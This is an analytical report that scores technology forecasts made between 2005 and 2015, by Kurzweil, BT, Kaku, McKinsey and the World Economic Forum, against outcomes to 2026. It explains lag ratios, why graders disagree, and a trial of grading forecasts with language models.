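# How technology forecasts from 2005 to 2015 turned out, field by field

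## The forecasts of 2005 to 2015 and the people who made them

Between 2005 and 2015, inventors, telecoms researchers, physicists, consultants and panels of executives published hundreds of technology forecasts about computing, artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology, brain technology and life extension. Many of the target dates have now passed, so comparing the forecasts with events can test the popular idea that such forecasts are too cautious about anything driven by computer hardware and too hopeful about anything biological. The comparison also bears on how much weight to give current AI forecasts with specific dates.

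Some of the forecasts were wrong by a huge margin. The *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005), a list of future developments from the British telephone company BT, included "Androids form 10% of population" under the years 2016 to 2020. Neild and Pearson did not specify which population, but 10% would mean more than six million humanoid robots in Britain alone, or more than 700 million worldwide. No country was close to that share in 2020, and none is now.

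Other forecasts underestimated progress. In *Disruptive Technologies* (2013), the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, forecast that battery packs for electric cars would cost about $160 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025. They averaged $99 that year in the research firm BloombergNEF's annual survey, according to *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Hit Record Low at $108/kWh* (2025). The survey's average for batteries of all kinds had already reached $139 in 2023, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025), so prices fell below McKinsey's forecast at least two years early.

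The android entry is an overshoot, meaning that the forecast predicted more progress than happened, or predicted it sooner. The battery figure is an undershoot, meaning that the forecast predicted less progress than happened, or predicted it later. Writers use "undershooting" both for forecasts that fell below the outcome and for outcomes that fell below the forecast. Here, both terms describe the forecast and refer to progress, not to the size of the number. McKinsey's $160 is an undershoot because it predicted less progress, even though it is higher than $99.

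### Where the dates came from

Five works supply most of the sample, and their authors reached their dates in very different ways.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, made forecasts by extrapolating trends. He had begun modelling trends in electronics, memory and communications because, in his experience, most inventions fail through bad timing. He used data he gathered in the 1990s to formulate what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology improves exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period, while most people expect it to add a constant amount. He concluded that most long-range forecasters badly underestimate the future because they assume today's pace of change will continue. This claim can be tested against the record of forecasts. He also recognized the opposite mistake, citing investors in internet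 shares between 1997 and 2000, who expected far more than even exponential growth could deliver.

A Nobel laureate had said in a debate that self-replicating machines built molecule by molecule were a hundred years off. Kurzweil accepted that estimate as a hundred years of work at today's rate, but held that the rate doubles every decade, and so arrived at 25 calendar years. That figure follows if the first decade runs at twice today's rate (20 years' worth of progress), the second at four times (40) and the next five years at eight times (40). This credits each decade with a speed that it reaches only at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, progress over T years is (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1), which gives about 67 years' worth after 25 years, and the full century takes about 30. The five-year difference is modest over such a span, but it arises even if the doubling is accepted. Elsewhere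 in the same chapter, Kurzweil expected twenty years' worth of progress in the first fourteen years of the century. The smooth formula gives 24 for that period and the decade-by-decade count gives 36, so he did not use the same method for both conversions.

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that the "Singularity", a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, will come in 2045. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, traces the date to a hardware trend and a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s, and the world was already spending over $10^11 a year on computation when he wrote. Anyone can check the hardware trend against price lists, but there is no comparable test for the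 guess. His shorter-range claims are easier to check. When James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight, Kurzweil answered that the drugs would be available in five to ten years.

Neild and Pearson drew on BT's previous timeline, the web, magazines, newsletters and "chats with world experts", and arranged the result under 18 headings, from artificial intelligence to wearable technology. Most entries are a single line with a band of years. The bands overlap (2006–2010, 2008–2012, 2011–2015, 2013–2017, 2016–2020) and widen to whole decades from the 2020s on. The editors used no trend curves and gave no reasons for their dates. They offered the list as material for workshops and asked readers to consider whether each item was likely and whether its date was too soon or too late. They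 did not promise that any of the developments would happen, writing, "We are just saying they are possible". The dates are still informative, because the editors chose 2016–2020 for androids when they could have chosen the 2050s, where they put the humanoid robots that beat the England football team.

For *Physics of the Future* (2011), the physicist Michio Kaku interviewed more than 300 scientists and other thinkers and asked them to reason from technologies that existed at least as prototypes. He sorted the answers into eight subjects and three periods. Air University's review of the book gives the periods as the present to 2030, 2030 to 2070, and 2070 to 2100. Most of his forecasts cannot be scored yet because the periods are so long. In an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *Is this sci fi*, he admitted that "predictions will always be flawed" but called his book the most authoritative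 attempt to predict the coming century.

A forecast based on interviews can overestimate progress in the subjects whose champions the author met and miss other subjects altogether. Gershenfeld (2011), reviewing Kaku's *Physics of the Future* under the same title, called the result "a kind of future by committee". He pointed out that the book includes printed organic displays as electronic paper but omits the electronic ink that e-book readers already used, and he blamed such gaps on the choice of interviewees. The book also placed real-time speech translation in the future, although it was already on sale as a phone app. Gershenfeld also found that Kaku passed on enthusiasts' descriptions of their own work without asking whether the physics allowed it.

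The McKinsey team picked twelve technologies and estimated the economic impact that each could have in 2025. They said they were estimating potential, not predicting. They used 2025 as the horizon for the whole study, so the date isn't a judgement about when any particular thing would happen. Almost any outcome is consistent with an estimate of potential impact, since potential can go unused. A price for battery packs in 2025, however, can be checked against the market price, whatever the team called it.

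The last of the five, the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), reports a survey that the organisation's council on software and society ran in March 2015. The survey collected 816 responses from executives and experts in information and communications technology. The council had drawn up 21 "tipping points", such as the first implantable mobile phone on sale, and respondents said when they expected each to arrive, with options from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or "never". The council then calculated the average expected year for each tipping point, which ranged from 2018 to 2027, and the share of respondents who expected it within ten years.

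The average years can mislead, because the council calculated them without the respondents who answered "never". If half the respondents thought a development was impossible and the other half expected it soon, its average year would still be early. The questions also went beyond the respondents' expertise, ranging from company audits to the transplant of a 3D-printed liver.

### Three kinds of claim

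The five works make different kinds of claims, which require different things to happen for them to come true. Neild and Pearson's list includes clear examples of each kind.

A component forecast predicts a measured quantity, such as speed, cost or density. One example is the forecast of "chips with 10 billion transistors" for 2011–2015. Engineers can make such a forecast come true without persuading the public of anything, although they need funding for the factory.

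A first-instance forecast is a prediction that something will be done or sold for the first time, such as "Hotel in orbit", forecast for 2013–2017. A single success makes the forecast correct, however expensive or short-lived it is.

An adoption forecast is a prediction that a given share of people, products or activity will use a technology. For example, Neild and Pearson expected half the world's population to have internet access and processing capability in 2013–2017. For such a forecast to come true, the technology must exist, people must want it and be able to afford it, and often a regulator must permit it.

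The mix of forecast types differs from source to source. Of the World Economic Forum's 21 items, eight are first-instance forecasts and thirteen are adoption forecasts, if a target of a trillion internet-connected sensors counts as adoption. None is a component forecast, whereas Kurzweil starts from component trends and derives his other forecasts from them. So if his accuracy on a subject differs from that of the survey respondents, the reason may be the kind of claim rather than the forecaster's skill. Differences in accuracy between computing and medical forecasts may have the same explanation.

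### Weaknesses of the sample

This sample of the decade's forecasts is not random. Kurzweil and Kaku wrote popular books, and bold dates help such books sell and be remembered. The sample includes few of engineers' internal plans or cautious specialists' estimates. It allows comparisons between fields and between kinds of claim, but it cannot show the average accuracy of everyone who made forecasts at the time.

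The five works are not independent either. Neild and Pearson openly collected other people's predictions. The World Economic Forum illustrated its item on implants with a Yahoo News article that repeated a prediction by the chip maker Intel of practical brain-computer interfaces by 2020. An internet-connected contact lens appears in Kaku's book and, as an "active contact lens", in the BT list. Gershenfeld remarked that one could have assembled Kaku's picture of 2100 from the covers of popular science magazines. When several of these authors agree on a development, they may only have read the same articles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

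Some forecasts are also too vague to check. No one could establish whether "Emotional jewellery" or "Digital bubble" has arrived. "Dual architecture" appears in the BT list under homes for 2008–2012 and again, in the plural, under machine input and output for 2011–2015, with no explanation in either place. "Video tattoos" also has two different date ranges. Better-known forecasters have faced the same complaint, as the title of IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* suggests, although Kurzweil did stake $20,000 on one claim, that a machine will pass as human by 2029. Leaving out vague items skews a sample towards hardware, because prices and processor speeds are easy to state exactly.

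### Which items count

All 21 of the World Economic Forum's items go into the sample, including those on subjects such as traffic lights and blockchains (shared digital ledgers) that lie outside the main fields. Taking the list whole removes any chance to pick the failures or the successes. An item from the other four works has to pass four tests:

- Its author published it between 2005 and 2015 with a year, a band of years or a number of years attached.
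- The last year of the band is 2026 or earlier.
- It names a quantity, a share or an event that public records can settle.
- It concerns computing, AI, robots and vehicles, solar panels and batteries, biotechnology and medicine, brain technology or life extension.

An item that appears twice counts once, under its later date. Claims due after 2026, such as Kurzweil's for 2029 and 2045, can serve as context but get no score. The table shows how the tests apply to some of Neild and Pearson's entries.

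| Entry | Dates | In or out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with 10 billion transistors | 2011–2015 | In: component forecast |
| Supercomputers with speed exceeding 1 ExaFLOPS (10^18 operations per second) | 2011–2015 | In: component forecast |
| Androids form 10% of population | 2016–2020 | In: adoption forecast; fails on any reading of "population" |
| Fully auto-piloted cars | 2016–2020 | In: first-instance forecast, but "fully" needs a definition |
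| Human knowledge exceeded by machine knowledge | 2016–2020 | Out: no agreed measure |
| Hotel in orbit | 2013–2017 | Out: space travel is not among the fields |
| AI Entity awarded Nobel Prize | 2020s | Out: the band runs to 2029 |

More of the BT entries meet the criteria than this report can use, so those that contain a number get priority, followed by those that predict the first time something will happen. This last step takes judgement, and a reader who repeated it would probably get an overlapping but not identical list. Where the five works contain few forecasts whose dates have passed, the sample also includes forecasts that other people made in the same decade. Most of these additions are forecasts that people still remember, often because they failed, so they are weak evidence of how often forecasts in a field go wrong.

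## How a dated forecast is scored and why graders disagree

A grader has to make several choices to score Neild and Pearson's forecast that half the world's population would have internet access, dated 2013–2017, and two careful graders could arrive at different years. Yet this forecast looks as easy to check as any in the sample, since it names a share and a period, and a United Nations agency publishes the figures. Vaguer forecasts leave far more room for disagreement. People who have graded Kurzweil's forecasts, including Kurzweil himself, have put his accuracy anywhere from 7% to 94%.

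### Scoring one forecast step by step

The grader first decides what "access" means. It could mean living within range of a network or going online, and many more people meet the first test. Official statistics count internet users, so going online is the practical test. The entry also mentions processing capability, but this adds little because any device that can go online has some.

The forecast gives a range of years, so the event counts as on time if it happened from 2013 to 2017, and the grader measures how early or late it was from the midpoint, 2015. The forecast's threshold is 50%. Many forecasts instead use words like "common" or "routinely", so the grader has to choose a number. It is best to choose it before looking up the outcome, because afterwards it is easy to pick the number that gives the expected verdict.

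The obvious source of evidence is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for information and communication technologies. ITU (2018) estimated that 51.2% of people, or 3.9 billion, were using the internet at the end of 2018, its first estimate above half. ITU explains that it models the current year from data on earlier years, and that it cut its estimate for 2019 from 54% to 51% when new data arrived. If only 51% of people were online in 2019, the share in 2018 was probably still below half. ITU also revises estimates upwards, and raised its figure for 2024 from 5.5 billion people to 5.8 billion. ITU's *Statistics* gives 60% for 2020 and 74% for 2025, so the share had clearly passed half by 2020, and the crossing year is 2018 or 2019.

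The verdict is therefore a narrow overshoot, one or two years past the end of the band. The lag ratio expresses the delay as a proportion of the time the forecasters allowed:

lag ratio = (year of the event − year of publication) / (forecast year − year of publication)

Neild and Pearson published in 2005, so the ratio is 13/10 = 1.3 if the crossing came in 2018 and 14/10 = 1.4 if it came in 2019. The crossing took 30% to 40% longer than they expected. The ratio would be only 1.1 or 1.2 if measured against the last year of the band, so the choice between the midpoint and the last year matters more here than ITU's revisions do. Using the midpoint also means that a forecast can come true on time, in the last year of its band, and still have a ratio above 1.

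A ratio of actual to predicted time is fairer than a plain count of years, because a three-year delay is a larger error in a five-year forecast (a ratio of 1.6) than in a thirty-year forecast (1.1).

Component forecasts often give a quantity for a fixed year. The grader can then calculate a shortfall factor, which is the forecast quantity divided by the actual quantity in that year. This works only for quantities where more is better, so a price has to be inverted first. McKinsey's battery forecast of $160 per kilowatt-hour becomes 1/160 of a kilowatt-hour per dollar, and the actual figure was 1/99. Dividing the forecast by the actual figure gives 99/160, or about 0.6. A factor below 1 is an undershoot, meaning the actual quantity exceeded the forecast.

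The same miss can look small by its lag ratio and large by its shortfall factor. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, a review of his own record, Kurzweil (2010) defended a forecast from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that a top supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops (20 × 10^15 operations per second) by 2009. A critic had called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that it was off by only a few years, since IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine to start work in 2012. On that date, the forecast would have taken 13 years to come true instead of 10, a lag ratio of 1.3. But when he replied, a year after the forecast date, the forecast speed was still nearly 8 times that of the world's fastest computer, a shortfall factor of nearly 8. Both men had a point, because supercomputer speeds grow so fast that a delay of a few years can mean a very large shortfall.

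### Forecasts that have not come true yet

When a forecast event hasn't happened yet, there is no event year to put into the formula, but a minimum lag ratio can still be calculated. In 2005, Neild and Pearson forecast androids for 2016–2020. The midpoint, 2018, was 13 years away. By the end of 2026, 21 years had passed, so the lag ratio is at least 21/13, or about 1.6, and it will rise each year until the androids appear.

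Leaving out events that have not happened yet makes forecasters look more punctual than they were. Suppose someone made ten forecasts in 2005, all for 2015, and six have come true with an average lag ratio of 1.2. The other four are still open at the end of 2026, so each has a ratio of at least 21/10, or 2.1. The average for all ten is then at least 1.56, and if any of the four never happens, there is no finite average. The median is safer because the fifth and sixth lowest ratios are already known, and the median is halfway between them however long the other four take.

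The distortion is worst for recent forecasts. If a forecast made in 2015 for 2025 has come true by the end of 2026, its lag ratio is at most 1.1. Averaging only that year's successes would therefore show almost perfect timing, even if most of the predicted dates were decades too early.

### One author, many scores

Kurzweil's 1999 book is too old for the sample, but several people have graded its forecasts, and their results show how much a score depends on the grader.

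Kurzweil listed 147 forecasts for 2009 in the book. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and combined the first two groups to get 86%. Earlier the same year, according to IEEE Spectrum, he had counted only 108 forecasts in the book, with 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. Those two groups made up 94% of the total.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. Of the nine volunteers' ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, at 30% and 57%.

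Armstrong repeated the exercise after the book's forecasts for 2019 came due, using 105 statements and 34 assessors. Just over half of the ratings were "false", and about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". The software engineer Dan Luu later graded a list of Kurzweil's forecasts from Wikipedia, with dates from 1985 to 2019, and found 4 out of 59 correct.

| Grader | What they graded | Judged right |
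|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 forecasts for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 forecasts for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Armstrong's second group | 172 statements for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | 59 forecasts for 1985–2019 | 7% |

Kurzweil's and Luu's percentages are shares of forecasts, while Armstrong's are shares of all the ratings his volunteers gave. Luu objected that Armstrong's figures do not show how many forecasts came true, because assessors could skip statements. When Luu averaged the ratings for each of the 105 statements and rounded to the nearest grade, only three came out as "true". Just 32, or 30%, came out as "false", although about half of all the ratings were "false". Averaging moves a statement's score towards the middle of the scale when assessors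 disagree, so it reduces the number of clear failures as well as clear successes.

### Where the gap comes from

Kurzweil's "essentially correct" category is the easiest cause of disagreement to measure. He explained it through his bet that a machine would pass as human by 2029. If one passed in 2033, he would lose the money, but he argued that his vision of the future would still have been right because his opponents expected the event to take centuries or never happen. His argument has some merit, since he made the bet in 2002 and a pass in 2033 would give a lag ratio of only 31/27, or 1.15. But in October 2010 the 12 "essentially correct" forecasts had not come true, so he was grading them on a new forecast that they would do so within a year or two.

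Removing those 12 lowers his score only to 78%. If Armstrong's undecided ratings are also excluded, the first group of volunteers gives him 48%. The remaining gap of 30 percentage points must come mainly from how the graders divided up the text and how they read it.

How a text is divided into forecasts can, by itself, change its score a great deal. In the chapter on 2009, Armstrong at first counted 63 paragraphs of forecasts, Kurzweil counted 108 and then 147, and Armstrong's final list had 172 statements. Suppose a forecast has three parts, and each part has an independent 70% chance of being right. A grader who scores the parts separately would expect a score of 70% on average, while one who requires all three to be right would expect 34%.

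Kurzweil often split a single sentence into separate forecasts when scoring. One sentence said that interactive games would routinely include all-encompassing sights and sounds, but that a satisfactory equivalent for touch was not yet available. He counted this as two correct forecasts, the second being that the equivalent for touch would still be missing. Armstrong's list had the same problem. One of his volunteers, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, had marked "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" as false and the next statement, that local roads were still mostly conventional, as true. The second statement was hardly a forecast, yet it offset a serious miss.

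Splitting a forecast into separate claims can also lower its score. If three claims depend on a fourth that fails, a grader who counts them separately records four misses instead of one. Many of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 assumed that virtual reality would become common, and they failed together. A list of 105 statements therefore provides much less evidence than 105 unrelated forecasts would.

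Graders also disagree because they read particular words differently. Kurzweil had written that cables "are disappearing" and that devices such as printers and displays communicate by short-range wireless. He marked this correct, arguing that he had not said the cables would be gone. Armstrong, in an office full of cables, called it weakly true in a trial run of ten forecasts. Luu called it false because cables were still nowhere near disappearing in 2022. The three largely agreed on the facts, but Kurzweil graded the first claim as a description of a trend, while Luu expected to see its result. Armstrong's verdict seems the most reasonable, since wireless devices had spread but had not become the norm that the second claim describes.

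The forecast about dictation is clearer. Kurzweil predicted that people would create most text with speech recognition software, and that the software would be far more accurate than human transcribers. He conceded that dictation did not produce the majority of text, but still graded the forecast "partially correct" because a dictation app had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009. Armstrong marked it false because people still typed and official tests in the United States showed that the software made more errors than human transcribers. The word "majority" set a threshold, and dictation fell far short of it. Kurzweil gave himself partial credit for the technology's existence, which was not what he had predicted. However, he left partially correct forecasts out of his 86% score, which would have been 98% with them included.

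Kurzweil and Luu disagreed for a different reason about the forecast that people would use computer displays built into eyeglasses, with a tiny laser projecting images onto the retina. Kurzweil marked it correct because some army units had such displays and Japanese companies were selling them. Luu marked it false because pilots were already wearing head-mounted displays in 1999. Kurzweil's reading fits the literal words better, but Luu had found a useful test: a forecaster gets no credit under a loose reading that would have made the forecast true on the day it was published.

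IEEE Spectrum applied similar reasoning to a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would take over some of their functions, the audience may already have owned such devices, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

Graders sometimes disagree about facts. Kurzweil forecast in 1999 that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and he at first defended the forecast by saying that many if not most semiconductors were already made that way. IEEE Spectrum replied that they were a niche product, citing a market survey that projected they would make up about 25% of memory chips and 6% of other semiconductors by 2015. In his full review, Kurzweil narrowed the claim to image sensors and microscopic mechanical devices but still counted the forecast as true. Market data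 could have settled the dispute if the forecast had specified a percentage.

The score also depends on which forecasts are graded. Kurzweil complained that critics picked out his failures, and he had reason to, because one critic had listed three accurate forecasts and five false ones from a book that contained well over a hundred. Kurzweil's own list covered the whole chapter, which is a strength, but it included safe statements, such as that most people would prefer to keep private information under their own physical control.

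Luu did not choose the items on the Wikipedia list, and used the list because a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited it to support the 86% figure. The list combined items from several books, paraphrased Kurzweil briefly instead of quoting him, and left out some well-known misses, including a forecast about lifespans. Luu graded strictly, marking false a forecast that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books because only the book-sized ones had arrived. Luu also set aside a few technical items without checking them, reasoning that Kurzweil's record was already so poor that they would make no difference, which is a weak reason to drop them. Including some arguable cases would raise the score from 7% to 11% (7 out of 62), so Luu's low figure does not depend on them. But Luu's figure covers a different set of forecasts from Kurzweil's 86%, so it cannot directly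 refute it.

None of these scores accounts for how difficult the forecasts were. Armstrong considered even 30% much better than chance, because a detailed forecast can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at judging himself. Luu replied that the successes were mostly the dull items, such as the absence of a global economic collapse, and that a forecaster deserves credit for boldness only if some of the bold forecasts come true. Deciding between them would require knowing what other informed people expected in 1999, but nobody collected their answers to the same questions at the time.

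These disputes are a reason to grade the forecasts of 2005 to 2015 strictly. The grader should judge each sentence as a whole and as written, and should reject any reading that was already true at publication. The lag ratio then gives credit to a forecast that narrowly missed its date, without counting it as correct.

### Grading by language model

Grading forecasts by hand is slow. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research spent about eight person-weeks collecting and scoring the forecasts of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer tested whether language models could do part of this work. Spicer gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, a newspaper article by Asimov and asked them to extract its technology forecasts. The models then scored each forecast on a scale much like Arb's: 2 for clearly right,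 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 for clearly wrong.

Arb's human readers found 14 forecasts in the article. In the run that Spicer reported, the model found 15, which matched 10 of the human readers' forecasts. Some of the model's forecasts overlapped, and several matched the same human one. The model missed two forecasts about birth rates, perhaps because they did not look like technology forecasts, and two about space, which it may have merged with others. The model and the human graders gave the same score to 7 of the 10 matched forecasts.

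Agreement in 7 out of 10 cases is promising, but the test was very small. With ten cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere between about 35% and 93%. The result is also partly due to tuning, because Spicer had adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's generally harsher scores closer to Arb's. A fair test would use articles that played no part in that tuning. Spicer also gave no figure for how often two people would agree on the same forecasts, so it is hard to say whether 70% is good.

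The models were also inconsistent in how they split an article into separate forecasts. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 in the same article, even with its settings fixed to reduce random variation, and o1 found between 12 and 17. Human graders of Kurzweil's book also disagreed, counting between 63 and 172 forecasts.

Models are much better now than they were then, and a current one would probably be more consistent. It could also apply a single set of rules to thousands of forecasts, which no group of volunteers has managed. But people would still have to choose the rules, and one of the open questions Spicer listed was which scoring system readers would find useful and trust a model to apply.

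## Twenty-one forecasts for 2025 from one survey, scored one by one

The World Economic Forum's March 2015 survey is the fairest test in the sample, because all 21 of its forecasts are counted and share the same deadline. Fourteen of the 21 tipping points had not happened by the end of 2025. The other seven had happened on some reading of their wording, but all seven are open to dispute. The average respondent had expected about sixteen to happen by then.

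### What the respondents' answers mean

The council that ran the survey excluded "never" answers from its average years. It had considered counting them as an arbitrary number, such as 50, but judged that less sound.

Leaving out the respondents who answered "never" hardly affects some of the average dates. Only 1% said that driverless cars would never make up a tenth of the cars on US roads. But 30.5% said that no company would ever have an AI on its board. The remaining respondents gave an average date of 2026, eleven years after the survey. Counting "never" as 50 years would raise the average wait to 0.695 × 11 + 0.305 × 50, or about 23 years, and move the date to 2038. The same change would move the date for storing 10% of global GDP on blockchains from 2027 to about 2035.

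The share of respondents who expected a tipping point within ten years is a better basis for scoring, because "never" answers count against the forecast. The ten years ended in March 2025, but the council labelled the results "by 2025", so tipping points reached by the end of that year count here. The share also includes people who answered "it has already happened", which matters for several of the disputable items.

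### The seven disputable outcomes

Respondents rated an AI joining a corporate board the least likely of the forecasts, yet the case that it came true is among the strongest. On 2 October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI system called SKAI as a voting member of its board, according to the fund's own announcement, *First in the Region* (2025). Marabai (2025), in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, reported that SKAI could vote on strategic, financial and governance matters. SKAI took part in a board meeting in October, according to the fund's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), and the fund's *Board of Directors* web page lists it with seven people.

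The legal difficulty, as Ospanov (2025) pointed out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, is that only a natural person can be a director under Kazakh company law. The fund replied that its own statute lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov answered that this rule doesn't determine who is eligible. He also asked who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes by post, since a director may not delegate the job.

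An earlier candidate was VITAL, an algorithm that the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures named to its board in 2014. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that VITAL would vote on investments, but the firm's managing partner said in 2017 that it was an observer with no vote. SKAI is therefore the better candidate, though its vote may not be valid.

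Whether the forecast of a first tax collected through a blockchain came true is disputable, because governments used intermediaries. In November 2018 Ohio began letting businesses pay 23 kinds of state tax in cryptocurrency, which moves between owners on a blockchain. But a payment company converted the money into dollars before it reached the state, according to *Ohio Accepts Digital Currency for Taxes*, an article by NASBA, the association of US state accountancy boards. Ohio suspended the scheme within a year, after fewer than ten businesses had used it, according to The Next Web's *Ohio businesses can no longer use Bitcoin to pay taxes* (2019).

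A scheme in the Swiss canton of Zug has lasted longer. The canton has accepted tax payments in Bitcoin and Ether from individuals and companies since February 2021, and in 2023 it raised the limit to 1.5 million francs per bill, according to its *Tax payments with cryptocurrencies*. Zug also works with a private company, Bitcoin Suisse, according to the canton's *Canton Zug accepts cryptocurrencies for tax payments* (2020). In both places, taxpayers paid a government by sending money over a blockchain, which fits the forecast's wording. The council's own example, a small tax built into the blockchain and charged on each transaction, was more ambitious.

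Three more items had arguably happened before the survey:

- **A city of more than 50,000 people without traffic lights.** Sammartino, in *Why predicting the future is more about sociology than technology*, a critical response to the survey, said that hundreds of such cities already existed, though he named none. Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, is one. The council had in mind a "smart city" whose connected roads and vehicles make lights unnecessary, and no city of that size has got rid of its lights that way.
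- **A robotic pharmacist in the United States.** A hospital pharmacy at the University of California, San Francisco had robots preparing doses in 2011. No robot holds a pharmacist's licence.
- **A government that replaces its census with big data.** Denmark has compiled its census from administrative registers since 1981. Whether registers are "big data" is a matter of taste, but no government has replaced its census with the newer kinds of data that the phrase usually suggests, such as phone records.

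Anyone who answered "it has already happened" for these three forecasts could defend that answer, but a forecast gets no credit under a reading that was already true in 2015.

Whether the forecast of the first 3D-printed car in production came true depends on how much of the car must be printed and how many cars count as production. Local Motors, an American company, showed a car with a printed body in 2014, later built a small number of largely printed shuttle buses, and closed in 2022. Other makers sell cars with some printed parts. Sammartino had raised the same problem with the word "production" and doubted that printing could compete with a production line.

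The last disputable item is the forecast that 80% of people would have a digital presence. ITU (2026) estimates that 74% of people used the internet in 2025, so the forecast fails if a presence requires going online. The council defined it more loosely, to include the traces people leave on online platforms. Under that definition, people who never go online may count if they appear in photographs their relatives post, but nobody has measured how many do. The forecast also fails if a presence means owning a mobile phone. ITU reports that 84% of people aged ten and over own one, but children under ten are about a sixth of the world's population and few of them do, so the share of all people is probably nearer 70%.

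### All 21 verdicts

Most of the failures have no announcement to cite, because companies don't announce that a product, such as an implantable phone, is still not on sale. These forecasts are scored as failures either because no case is known or because the forecast was so far from the available data that better data would be unlikely to change the verdict.

| Tipping point | Expected by 2025 | Outcome | Verdict |
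|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wearing clothes connected to the internet | 91.2% | Smartwatches are common, connected clothes are rare | Did not happen |
| 90% of people with unlimited, free storage | 91.0% | ITU: only 74% of people online | Did not happen |
| 1 trillion sensors connected to the internet | 89.2% | No exact count, but connected devices number in the tens of billions | Did not happen |
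| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | Robots prepared medicines before 2015; none is a licensed pharmacist | Disputable |
| 10% of reading glasses connected to the internet | 85.5% | Millions of smart glasses, billions of people who wear glasses | Did not happen |
| 80% of people with a digital presence | 84.4% | ITU: 74% online; no measure of other traces | Disputable |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 84.1% | Small numbers of partly printed vehicles | Disputable |
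| First government to replace its census with big data | 82.9% | Registers replaced some censuses long before 2015 | Disputable |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 81.7% | None on sale | Did not happen |
| 5% of consumer products printed in 3D | 81.1% | Printing remains a niche method for consumer goods | Did not happen |
| 90% of the population using smartphones | 80.7% | ITU: 84% of people aged ten and over own any mobile phone | Did not happen |
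| 90% of the population with regular internet access | 78.8% | ITU: 74% online | Did not happen |
| Driverless cars making up 10% of cars on US roads | 78.2% | Thousands of robotaxis among nearly 300 million vehicles | Did not happen |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76.4% | No known transplant | Did not happen |
| 30% of corporate audits performed by AI | 75.4% | AI assists, but human auditors direct and sign audits | Did not happen |
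| First tax collected via a blockchain | 73.1% | NASBA and Canton of Zug: tax payments in cryptocurrency | Disputable |
| Over 50% of home internet traffic for appliances and devices | 69.9% | Entertainment, mostly video, still dominates | Did not happen |
| More trips by car sharing than in private cars | 67.2% | Private cars remain far ahead | Did not happen |
| First city of over 50,000 people with no traffic lights | 63.7% | Thimphu qualified before 2015 | Disputable |
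| 10% of global GDP stored on blockchains | 57.9% | Cryptocurrencies peaked at under 4% | Did not happen |
| First AI on a corporate board | 45.2% | Samruk-Kazyna: SKAI, with a contested right to vote | Disputable |

A reader could challenge a few of the failures too. Auditors probably use some AI in more than 30% of corporate audits, but the forecast was that AI would perform them. The council illustrated connected clothes with the Apple Watch, so it might have counted smartwatches. Even then, the forecast required more than 800 million users, or 10% of the world's people, and most estimates of smartwatch users are lower.

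### Sixteen expected, seven at most

The 21 shares add up to 1,624.1%, so if everyone answered every question, the average respondent expected 16.2 of the 21 tipping points to occur by 2025. Seven occurred on a generous count and none on a strict count, which requires something new since 2015 that indisputably fits the wording. The tax payments and SKAI are the strongest cases among the seven because both were new and fit the wording reasonably well, so two is a sensible middle figure.

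Comparing these counts with 16.2 may be a little harsh, because a person who answers "within ten years" may mean only that the event is more likely than not by then. If sixteen such answers each had a 51% chance of being right, only about eight would be expected to come true. On this interpretation, the generous count of seven is close to the minimum the respondents' answers implied, but a count of two or zero is still far below it.

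Readers of the survey, however, could easily have taken the shares as probabilities. The Brier score measures the accuracy of probabilities by averaging the squared difference between each one and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. The survey's shares score 0.45 on the generous count and 0.61 on the strict one, both worse than the 0.25 that someone would score by giving every item a 50% chance.

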